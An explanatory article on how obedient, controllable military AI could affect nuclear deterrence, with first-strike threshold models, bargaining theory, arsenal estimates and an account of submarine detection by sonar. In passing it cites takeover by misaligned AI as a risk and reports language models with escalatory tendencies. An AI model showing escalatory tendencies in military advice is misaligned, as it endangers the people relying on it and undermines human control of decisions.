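# Nuclear and military stability when AI weapons obey their owners

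## Nuclear deterrence and the assumption of obedient military AI

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Since the Cold War, it has depended on forces that an enemy could not expect to destroy in a single strike, because some are hidden, some are mobile and some are protected by thick concrete. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks relevant to deterrence, including searching for hidden weapons and planning strikes. Much of the worry about military AI concerns machines that disobey the people in charge of them, but there is also the question of whether AI that does exactly what its government wants could make war between nuclear powers more likely.

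Controllable AI here means AI that reliably does what its authorised human operators intend, whatever those intentions are. This is an idealisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, includes a second line of defence in case training fails to produce such a system. The assumption is still useful because it separates the dangers that better control of AI could remove from those it could not. If a danger would persist even with perfectly controllable AI, it comes from what states choose to do, and states would have to deal with it.

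### Obedience, reliability and good intentions

Discussions of safe military AI often fail to distinguish three properties: obedience, reliability in the field and good intentions. An obedient system serves its operators' purposes. A reliable one gets the right answer in bad weather, under jamming and against decoys. Good intentions belong to the people who give the orders. A program that searches satellite images for missile launchers can be perfectly obedient and still mistake a fuel truck for a launcher. Even if it never made that mistake, it would be as useful to a government planning an attack as to one that fears an attack. Controllable AI is fully obedient, but it may or may not be accurate, depending on sensors, physics and the enemy's countermeasures, and its owners may still intend to attack.

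Shah and colleagues divide the risks of advanced AI along similar lines. They define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. A mistake is harm the system did not foresee, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In misuse, a user deliberately directs a system to cause harm, also against the developer's intent. Structural risks arise among multiple people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented them.

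Making AI controllable removes only the risk of misalignment. Military use is also hard to classify as misuse, because a government that orders an attack with a system built for attacks is using it as its developer intended. Much of the remaining risk is structural. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their plan, partly because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot provide.

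Obedience may make the other two properties more important. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligned general-purpose AI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They do not think the tradeoff is unavoidable in principle. They discuss future AI agents with general intelligence, but their reasoning also applies to narrower military systems, because the outcome depends more on the orders when a system carries them out more exactly.

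However, a bad outcome does not require bad intentions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of the European railways in 1914. On one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped to start and widen a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology can work as intended and still push well-meaning governments towards risky choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a possible parallel in nuclear weapons. AI might help some states to track missiles, submarines and command systems that were previously secure. The states that own those forces, including defensively minded ones, would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and the fighting that followed need not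 involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that the plausibility of this scenario "remains to be seen".

### Deterrence by second strike

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. It is the extreme case of counterforce, the targeting of an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. A second strike is retaliation by the nuclear forces that survive. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that striking first is suicidal as long as each side can absorb an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage. Deterrence therefore depends on the number of warheads that would survive and reach their targets, and a large arsenal that an enemy could hit all at once may deter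 less than a small one at sea.

The second strike also limits what strong states can demand of weaker ones. Winter-Levy gives the example of the United States and Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States loses its leverage on any issue where Russia cares enough to threaten nuclear escalation. In Winter-Levy's terms, nuclear weapons shift such contests from a balance of power to a balance of nerves. If a technology took away one side's second strike, the other side could therefore press its demands with less fear, even if no war followed.

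Lalwani names three ways a state could take away a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could destroy the rival's whole arsenal, which means locating every submarine and mobile launcher. It could disable nuclear command and control, the sensors, people, procedures and communications that a government uses to detect a nuclear attack and give orders. Or it could build missile defences good enough to make retaliation an empty threat. A state could also combine these methods. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, describes a common fear among potential adversaries of the United States that precise conventional weapons would destroy most of their missiles on the ground and missile defences would "mop up" the rest.

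States' confidence in their ability to retaliate may in turn affect how they use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that states have more reason to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems when they doubt their second strike than when they are sure of it. The article presents this as a theory because there is still little evidence on how militaries will bring AI into nuclear systems.

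### Five nuclear arsenals in 2026

Nuclear forces are based on land, at sea and in the air. Land-based missiles can be kept in silos, which are hardened underground launchers. An enemy knows where a silo is, so its missile can survive if the concrete and steel protect it or if it is launched before the attack arrives. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, survives by moving and hiding. At sea, nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and can stay submerged for months. Bombers are exposed at their bases, but they can disperse to other airfields or take off in a crisis.

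Spreading warheads across several kinds of force keeps a single breakthrough from exposing them all. This protection was not the main reason for the original American mix, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on strategic nuclear forces traces in large part to each military service's wish for a share of the arsenal.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates warhead numbers as of January 2026. The American and Russian figures by type of force cover warheads on missiles or at bomber bases. The other figures by type cover warheads assigned to each force, many of them in storage.

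| State | Land-based missiles | Ballistic missile submarines | Aircraft | Total stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400, all in silos, with 400 warheads | 14, with about 970 warheads | 65 bombers, with about 300 warheads | 3,700 |
| Russia | 324, in silos and on mobile launchers, with about 892 warheads | 13, with about 704 warheads | 60 bombers, with about 200 warheads | 4,400 |
| China | 475 intercontinental launchers (silo and mobile) and 300 of intermediate range, with 509 warheads | 6, with 72 warheads | 20 bombers, with 20 warheads | 620 |
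| France | None | 4, with 240 warheads | 50 fighters, with 50 warheads | 290 |
| Britain | None | 4, with 120 warheads | None | 225 |

The stockpiles also include reserves and, for the United States and Russia, shorter-range weapons: about 200 American bombs and nearly 1,800 Russian warheads.

Nuclear powers divide their warheads differently between land and sea. The United States keeps more than half of its deployed long-range warheads at sea. Russia has about half of its own on land-based missiles, and China assigns more than four-fifths of its whole stockpile to them. Britain relies on submarines alone, and only one, carrying about 40 warheads, is at sea at any given time. A new way of finding submarines would therefore threaten Britain's entire deterrent. Better detection of mobile launchers would not affect American or British forces, because neither country has any. Winter-Levy says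 the United States has none because voters would not accept nuclear missiles driving past their towns. A commission set up by Congress nevertheless advised the country in 2023 to consider mobile launchers.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, but may now have about 34 with its operational forces.

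These numbers are less settled than they were a few years ago. New START, which capped Russia and the United States at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, calculate that Russia could raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent with warheads it already has. Loading the bombers would take hours or days, the submarines months and the land-based missiles perhaps several years. Russia says it will keep to the old limits for now, although the United States has turned down its offer of a mutual commitment. The United States could also deploy several hundred more warheads from its reserve, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*. Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads, and President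 Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing its size. Because the treaty's data exchanges have ended, outside estimates of the Russian force will become less certain each year.

### Crisis stability and arms race stability

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it thinks war is near. Arms race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to build more or different weapons in response to the other. Strategists usually treat these as the two halves of "strategic stability", as Kurita does in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*.

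The idea of crisis stability owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, who described in 1960 how a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" could tip two frightened governments into a war neither had planned. Working out how large the advantage of striking first must be before this happens takes formal analysis ("When striking first can pay"). Acton prefers to limit the term to Schelling's mechanism, so that a crisis is unstable only when a state might use nuclear weapons because it fears the other is about to. The wider definition is more useful for studying AI, since a state with a sudden technical lead might strike because it expects to win, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

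Critics have long objected that wars begin over politics and that the technical details of missile forces decide very little. Acton accepts the premise, but crisis stability rests on the more modest claim that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is better that no government feels pushed to fire first. Likewise, AI that improves sensors will not create a territorial dispute between two nuclear powers, but it might affect what they do once the dispute has become a crisis and each is worried about its missiles.

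Both kinds of instability arise from vulnerability, and Acton treats them as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours or days, move existing weapons over months, or build more over years. The Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's forces on alert in October 1969 because he feared a Soviet nuclear attack. Nikita Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike the summer before.

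One condition can still improve while the other worsens, as China's build-up shows. China has refitted its six ballistic missile submarines with longer-range missiles, and they now appear to patrol almost continuously. Every Chinese warhead that could survive an attack reduces what an attacker could hope to gain, which is good for crisis stability. But rivals also see a growing arsenal. Kristensen and Korda note that the Biden administration signalled plans to counterbalance Russian and Chinese developments, possibly by loading some or all of the American reserve warheads. Neither that administration nor its successor had loaded them by the end of 2025, but China's safer deterrent had given the United States a reason to consider a larger one. China's new silo fields fit this pattern less clearly, because China seems to be pairing them with an early-warning system that would permit launch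 on warning, which means firing in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed ("Warning, command and the time left to decide").

### Military AI at work in 2026

Five uses of AI bear most directly on these forces: combining data from many sensors, analysing images, steering undersea drones, supporting commanders' decisions, and weapons research. Analysis and decision support are already in operational use. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon has used AI in recent operations, most notably for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. They write that nuclear command is a lower priority, though work continues on areas such as the cybersecurity of its networks. Kristensen and Korda describe a similar picture across the nuclear-armed states, where secrecy is heavy and the assumed uses are predictive maintenance,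 training simulators and routine monitoring of forces. At sea, the public record is more about research. Task Force Ocean, a programme of the US Office of Naval Research, set out to build large oceanographic datasets and train software to track better than human operators. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* discusses how AI could make sensor networks more useful in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and how it could do the same for drones that follow mobile launchers on land. Weapons research is the hardest of the five to describe precisely. Winter-Levy, speaking to 80,000 Hours, acknowledged that AI might invent new methods of detection that nobody can describe in advance.

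## When striking first can pay

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) illustrates the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar might shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder, knowing this, has a reason to shoot first. Two nuclear powers in a crisis face the same problem if the side that strikes first gains a large advantage.

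Schelling tried to show that each further round of suspicion between two rational players adds to the danger, but at first he could not. In his model, each player values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at h, suffering such an attack at −h, and a simultaneous attack at 0. Each also knows the probability P that the other will attack when it should not, whether through irrationality or by accident. Holding back is the better choice as long as P is below 1 − h, and suspicion about the other's suspicion does not change this result. If h is 0.5, a 20 percent chance of an irrational or accidental attack by each side changes nobody's decision, but a chance above 50 percent for either side makes both attack.

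The spiral does appear once governments rely on imperfect warning. A warning system can mistake a seagull for an aircraft, or the reverse, and reducing one error in a given system makes the other more likely. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will therefore act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and acts on weaker evidence too. Better technology usually helps, but Schelling notes that some improvements in warning would lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

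Because stability depends on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike, Schelling concluded that there are "military capabilities we might prefer not to have". A state may benefit from visibly limiting its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even from paying to improve its rival's warning system. Schelling thought the US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines, but that Americans should perhaps hope none existed.

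### The confidence an attacker needs

A simple model shows how the chance of success and the fear of attack combine. Suppose a government in a crisis must either strike now or wait. A strike disarms the opponent with probability s and gains W, or it fails and brings retaliation that costs D. If the government waits, the opponent strikes first with probability q, at a cost of L. Striking is then worth sW − (1 − s)D on average, and waiting is worth −qL. Striking pays when

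s > (D − qL) / (W + D)

Suppose W is 50 and D and L are both 1,000, so that suffering a nuclear attack is 20 times as bad as disarming the rival is good. If the government sees no risk of attack (q = 0), it needs to be 95 percent confident of success. If it puts the risk at 30 percent (q = 0.3), it needs only 67 percent. Doubling the gain when there is no risk of attack lowers the required confidence only from 95 to 91 percent, so fear does more than ambition to make a doubtful strike look worthwhile. These values are illustrative, and in the model a strike either succeeds completely or fails, whereas a real strike might destroy most of an arsenal and leave a few weapons.

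AI could change every term:

- **Chance of success (s).** Better tracking and faster strike planning raise it. Better decoys and concealment on the other side lower it, as do extra weapons. Schelling calculated that if each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, cutting a force of 200 to 100 survivors takes about 200 missiles, but cutting a force of 800 to 100 takes about 2,400.
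- **Cost of retaliation (D).** Missile defences lower it. So would an attack that nobody could trace. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that AI might prevent the United States from responding to an attack or make confident attribution impossible. As of November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough with the potential to undermine American military superiority, but they add that other countries would keep such a breakthrough secret.
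- **Risk of attack (q).** Accurate warning lowers it by preventing false alarms. A rival's new ability to find one's weapons raises it, as does pressure to decide quickly.
- **Cost of suffering a first strike (L).** Defences and better-protected forces lower it, which makes waiting safer.
- **Gain from disarming the rival (W).** A government might value this more if it expected the rival to gain a lasting lead in AI, a motive that also bears on attacks against AI programmes themselves ("How states build and prepare in response to each other").

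Some technologies change several terms at once. For example, missile defences may cope better with the few missiles that survive a first strike than with a full attack, in which case they reduce D more than L.

| Case | Confidence needed when q = 0 | Confidence needed when q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values (W = 50, D = L = 1,000) | 95% | 67% |
| Gain doubles (W = 100) | 91% | 64% |
| Defences halve the cost of retaliation and of a first strike (D = L = 500) | 91% | 64% |
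| Defences halve only the cost of retaliation (D = 500) | 91% | 36% |

In the last case, a frightened government would strike even though it expected the strike would probably fail, because it would rather face weakened retaliation than a full attack. The section "Missile defence and the odds of disarming a whole arsenal" covers how likely a strike is to succeed against a whole arsenal.

The model also gives the perceived risk of attack above which a strike with known odds of success becomes worthwhile. With the starting values, a government that has a 70 percent chance of disarming its rival gains by striking if it puts the risk of attack above 26.5 percent. If better tracking raises its chance to 90 percent, the threshold falls to 5.5 percent. Each government can also calculate its rival's threshold, and if that threshold is low, it has reason to fear an attack itself.

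### Reliability and the attacker's confidence

The government acts on its own estimate of s, which may be wrong. Suppose a tracking system makes a government 97 percent confident when the true odds are 80 percent. It would strike even in calm times, with an expected loss of 160. Better testing would expose the error and prevent the attack. But if engineers then improved the system until the true odds were 97 percent, the strike would have an expected gain of 18.5, and the government would have a sound reason to launch it.

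Better control can have the same effect. Suppose the 97 percent chance of success applies only if the AI follows its orders, and there is a 2 percent chance that it won't. The overall chance of success is then 95.1 percent, just under the 95.2 percent needed, so the government holds back. Making the AI fully controllable restores the chance to 97 percent, and striking becomes worthwhile. A government's doubts about its own AI are therefore a small deterrent, which progress in AI safety would weaken.

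Greater reliability in warning systems has the opposite effect, because a government that trusts its sensors is less likely to act on a false alarm. The net effect on stability depends on how much reliability improves in each role. Armed forces will probably want both improvements, and some of the same methods of analysing images and combining sensor data would help with both.

### Backing down and brinkmanship

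Some theorists doubt that mutual fear can drive rational states to war. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1989 that the dynamic Schelling described does not exist between rational adversaries, as Fearon (1995) notes in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. The model above also leaves out the option of giving way. If giving up something worth 100 would reliably end the danger, a government facing a 30 percent risk of attack would need 86 percent confidence, rather than 67 percent, to prefer a strike.

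But giving way doesn't always end the danger. Schelling points out that backing down can leave a state militarily vulnerable for a time. A government may also hold out because it expects its opponent to give way first. This is the basis of brinkmanship, which Schelling defines as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war, "a risk that one does not completely control". He compares it to trying to get a companion in a rowing boat to row. A threat to drown them both isn't believable, but rocking the boat may work because it might tip over even if neither person wants it to.

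Controllable AI would remove one source of this risk, since machines would not start a war against orders. Schelling's other sources are human. In a crisis, a decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished, or how an official with delegated authority reads a situation nobody planned for. Communications can fail and people can panic. As long as governments work this way, q will be above zero in any serious crisis. A state that thinks AI has given it an advantage may also push harder, raising the risk for both sides.

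### Why states fail to make a deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that foresee its costs should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon gives three reasons rational leaders might fail to do so: they may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, or the stakes may be impossible to divide.

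Private information is the problem AI seems most likely to ease. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that advanced AI might be less prone to the biases and emotions that distort human judgement, which would reduce conflict caused by misperception. A government with better estimates of the balance of forces should be less likely to start a war it will lose.

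But better analysis can't supply facts that a rival is hiding, and the most important facts may be ones that a state can't safely reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. Russia might have compromised if it had known what Japan knew, but Fearon points out that Japan could have spoiled its plan for winning by explaining it. A state that had learned to track its rival's submarines would face the same problem. Proving that it could track them would strengthen its bargaining position, but would also prompt the rival to change how it hid them.

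AI may even add to the secrets between rivals. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. After a secret cyberattack, one side could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised.

A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side has secrets. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a promise of peace. Let p₁ be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and p₂ its chance if it strikes second. If p₁ − p₂ is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the stakes, no peaceful division of the stakes will hold, because at least one side would do better by attacking.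 For example, if striking first raised a state's chance of winning from 40 to 70 percent, combined costs worth 20 percent of the stakes would not be enough to keep the peace.

Nuclear retaliation normally does so much damage that striking first cannot be worthwhile. A disarming strike would weaken that protection by increasing the advantage of attacking first rather than second and by sparing the attacker most of the damage. Controllable AI does not prevent this, and it may increase the advantage of attacking first.

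Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might let countries make binding commitments. A fully controllable system probably could not do so alone. A government could promise that its AI would never help with a first strike, but a system that obeys its owner would carry out a later order to break the promise. To bind its owner, the AI would have to be partly outside the owner's control, perhaps under a shared authority. AI could still help monitor an agreement, so each side would learn sooner if the other broke it.

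Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation for war, because states can usually trade concessions on other issues, take turns or draw lots. Powell goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that even when an issue is indivisible, there are agreements both sides prefer to fighting, but they have trouble committing to them. AI might suggest better trades, but a government that lost a draw could still reject the result.

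Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, he finds no sign that they thought those benefits made war unavoidable. They had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks such advantages more plausibly make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer deals that both sides would keep. This is a good reason to expect that AI would aggravate crises more often than it created them. It is less reassuring about a sudden breakthrough, because governments would have no experience of living at peace with the new technology.

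### War after alignment

Several recent authors argue that a danger of war would remain even if researchers learned to make AI do what its developers and users intend. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list five catastrophic risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. These are takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, collapse from accumulating disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. They argue that technical alignment alone would eliminate only the first.

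This is hard to dispute logically, but it doesn't establish how large the remaining risks are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three routes to nuclear war besides preventive war. Autonomous weapons could provoke escalation or attack command systems and nuclear forces very quickly. AI-based intelligence could locate warheads, missiles and submarines. AI involvement in military decisions could shorten the time available to make them or lead to worse choices.

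Controllability would remove part of the third route, since the evidence for it includes language models with escalatory tendencies and AI systems that an adversary could subvert. The paper also acknowledges that AI advice might make decisions more rational and so reduce the risk. Controllability doesn't affect the second route, where the danger depends on whether the search can succeed.

The case for preventive war rests on the stronger premise that AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this at first for the sake of argument and later question it. Domination might require a large lead over competitors, and a lead might be hard to keep if rivals could steal the models or sabotage their development. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the same situation and argues that there is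 a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. If nobody expects such a decisive advantage, much of the motive for striking first disappears.

Rendall and colleagues argue that worries about a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis" even if those worries are unjustified. They report that Fearon himself expects countermeasures to frustrate attempts to disarm a nuclear state, even attempts by a superintelligent AI.

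In the threshold model, this is true only under certain conditions. Suppose a state wrongly thinks its forces are exposed and has a 10 percent chance of disarming its rival. With the starting values, it would gain by striking only if it put the risk of attack at about 90 percent or higher. Fear alone is therefore unlikely to make a weak state start a nuclear war deliberately. Fear could more easily lead the state to disperse its weapons, delegate authority to fire them or prepare to launch on warning, any of which could lead to war by mistake. Much less fear is needed where a first strike would substantially reduce the retaliation, as in the last row of the table.

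Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect, because both competitors would suffer it whoever moved first. Tan's main case is misaligned AI. Nuclear deterrence usually works differently, because a government can avoid retaliation by not attacking. The two cases become alike when a government is certain that an attack is coming (q = 1). If D also equals L, the losses cancel, and any chance of success is enough to justify a strike.

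### Would leaders act on such sums?

One objection is that no leader decides on nuclear war by comparing expected values. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, reasoned that nuclear rivals were almost certain to fight, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Until 1949, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, yet the United States did not use its own against it. Many scholars attribute part of this record to a nuclear taboo, a widely shared belief that using these weapons is unacceptable whatever the military benefit. Leaders may also fear error, and those who have seen intelligence they were confident in turn out to be wrong would hesitate to stake a country on a computer's estimate.

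The model can include the taboo as a penalty that the attacker incurs whether or not the strike succeeds. If that penalty is 50, equal to the whole gain from disarming the rival, a government that sees no risk of attack will never strike, however good its odds. But if it sees a 30 percent risk of attack, the penalty raises the confidence it needs to strike only from 67 to 71 percent. A taboo strong enough to rule out aggression in calm times might therefore do little to restrain a government that believes it is about to be attacked. It would also offer less protection against a disarming strike with conventional weapons, which wouldn't break the taboo.

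Fear of error is a stronger restraint because it directly lowers the leader's confidence. It is also the restraint that better AI is most likely to weaken. A leader might reasonably doubt that an untested system had found every missile, but would have less reason to doubt it if the system had been right in years of exercises. Fear of error is also a reason to be cautious about waiting, since a government with faulty intelligence may be underestimating the risk of attack.

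The model can affect what leaders build even if it doesn't describe how they think. Schelling writes of having to plan on the conservative assumption that the other side will strike first, and planners who do so will consider what a rival's forces could achieve. A leader's scruples reassure a rival only if the rival believes in them. Schelling quotes General Leslie Groves, who remarked in 1957 that the Kremlin would be much less likely to attack the United States if it knew that the Americans would not attack first. A government that uses AI to find its rival's nuclear forces makes such a promise harder to believe, even if it only wants to defend itself.

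## Finding ballistic missile submarines

All five nuclear powers compared above keep warheads at sea. An attacker hoping to disarm one of them would therefore have to find every one of its submarines on patrol at about the same time ("Missile defence and the odds of disarming a whole arsenal"). Strategists have usually considered this infeasible, but during the Cold War the United States came closer to doing it than most of them knew.

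### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts accept. Much of their evidence concerns the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of underwater microphones that the US Navy began laying on the seabed in the 1950s. Sound travels more slowly as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. Because sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel slowest, low-frequency noise can stay in that layer and travel very far. SOSUS arrays detected submarines hundreds of miles away, according to the Naval Postgraduate School. Analysts also learned to isolate the steady tones of particular pumps, generators and gearboxes. These tones identify a submarine's class and sometimes the individual vessel, according to a history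 from the Naval Submarine League.

SOSUS could give aircraft and attack submarines only a rough area to search. Geography also helped, because early Soviet missiles had such a short range that the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The Yankee-class submarines also sailed on a strict schedule, which IUSSCAA's *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* gives as one reason the Americans tracked them so effectively in the 1970s. According to the Submarine Force Museum, USS Batfish, towing a 1,100-foot sonar array, intercepted one in the Norwegian Sea in March 1978 after American intelligence warned that it would probably sail.

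Owen Coté, a historian of submarine warfare whom Long and Green quote, writes that American submarines sometimes tracked a Soviet submarine for its entire patrol. They followed so closely that they collided with Soviet submarines at least three times in 1970. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

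The United States lost this acoustic advantage when the Soviet Navy moved its patrols to icy waters near home and built quieter submarines. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, the Brookings Institution analyst Stefanick (2025) thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain a comparable lead over Russia or China. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally run into each other, as a British and a French ballistic missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009. To find such submarines reliably, AI would have to restore much of the detection ability lost over decades of quieting.

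### From search to continuous tracking

A hunter has to complete five steps before firing: search an area, detect a signal, identify what made it, locate the source, and track the source until ordered to attack. AI could help with all five steps, but with some more than others.

Finding a submarine involves luck even with a perfect sensor, because it may move into water that the hunter has already checked. Stefanick calculates that a hunter must search for about three times as long as one complete sweep of the area takes to have a 95 percent chance of finding the submarine, and more than four times as long for a 99 percent chance. AI could plan better search routes by combining ocean data with knowledge of a submarine's habits, but it would learn little from a captain who moves at random.

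Machine learning has most to offer in detection. Sonar software has to classify sounds as submarine or noise thousands or millions of times an hour. If it classifies a million sounds an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in a million, the crew has 24 false contacts to investigate every day. As with early warning, a stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real targets, whereas a better program can recognise weaker signals at the same false alarm rate.

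Identification resembles the image and speech recognition that neural networks already do well. Stefanick accepts that neural networks can outperform older classifiers when they have enough training data, although nobody has published a comprehensive test of how well they work as noise and sound conditions change. The published systems also perform worse as the signal weakens. A defender can mislead them cheaply by playing a looped recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. The trick works better in shallow water, because distant sounds lose the high frequencies that would help expose it.

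A listening sonar usually gives only the direction of a noise, so to locate a submarine the hunter must manoeuvre or compare bearings from several places. To track it, the hunter must then join successive contacts into a course, but a series of false alarms can also look like a plausible course. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program fails even with unlimited computing power. At that point improving the program doesn't help, and the hunter needs better data. One way to get it is to combine the raw recordings from many sensors before deciding whether a target is present. This works well against weak signals, but it requires far more communication, and the defender can jam or cut the links.

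### What a sonar can hear

Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the hunter. A lecture on SOSUS at OLLI at George Mason University, an adult education programme, sets out the equation that governs it:

SE = SL − TL + AG − AN − RD

Every term is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which adding 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten and adding 6 multiplies it by about four.

- SL, the source level, is the loudness of the submarine near its hull.
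- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sensor.
- AG, the array gain, is the benefit of combining many microphones to listen in one direction and reject noise from others.
- AN, the ambient noise, is the background sound of ships, waves and marine life.
- RD, the recognition differential, is how far the signal must stand out from the noise before an operator or program can recognise it with an acceptable rate of false alarms.
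- SE, the signal excess, is what remains. If it is above zero, the sonar will probably detect the submarine.

Better software can lower RD and perhaps raise AG. It can't make the submarine louder or the sea quieter.

In deep water, sound spreads roughly as a sphere, and the transmission loss at a distance of r metres is 20 log₁₀(r) decibels. Suppose a submarine has a source level of 120 decibels, as one Chinese source reported for China's Jin class. If the array gain is 20 decibels, the noise 60 and the recognition differential 10 (all illustrative values), the sonar can detect the submarine until the loss reaches 70 decibels, at a range of 3.2 km. If AI lowers the recognition differential by 6 decibels, the range rises to 6.3 km. Any 6-decibel improvement doubles the range under spherical spreading, because 20 log₁₀(2) is about 6. In shallow water, the surface and seabed confine the sound,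 so it spreads more like a cylinder. The same improvement would quadruple the range there if the water and seabed absorbed no sound, but in practice they absorb a good deal.

Noise in the sea varies by much more than 6 decibels. Stefanick reports that noise in the deep central South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. Under spherical spreading, that changes the detection range tenfold. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, noise has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping has increased. A decade of that rise would more than cancel the software gain in the example.

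Submarines are also easier to hear when they move fast. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated that a SOSUS array near the Miyako Strait, south-west of Okinawa, would detect a slow submarine at between 5 and 63 km and a fast one at between 50 and 90 km. Ballistic missile submarines can move slowly on patrol. *Climate change and military power* (2024) argues that warmer seas will change how sound travels, and therefore how well submarines can hide. Programs trained on old recordings may then become less accurate.

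In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*, 2026), Sanchez examines the technologies that analysts most often name as threats to ballistic missile submarines. Sanchez finds that only AI processing of passive sonar can improve detection, that the improvement is gradual, and that a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. This assessment rests on unclassified research, so navies may have better systems than it covers. Unclassified work continues with *From Signals to Evidence* (2026), which applies large language models to passive detection and tests a case where the target is 25 km away and its signal is only as strong as the noise.

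### Covering an ocean

American ballistic missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres. A sensor with a range of 10 km covers 314 square kilometres, so covering 20 million square kilometres, a low figure for the patrol area, takes about 64,000 sensors. Doubling the range to 20 km cuts the number to about 16,000. Circles leave gaps unless they overlap, so full coverage needs about a fifth more sensors in each case.

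Moving hunters need fewer sensors but more time. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five ballistic missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of the Russian or Chinese patrol areas. The hunters travel at 10 km an hour and detect everything within 10 km, with no false alarms and no interference from the defender. They would need about 180 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding any particular submarine. The chance of having found all five would be about 10 percent after 60 days and still only 77 percent after 180 days.

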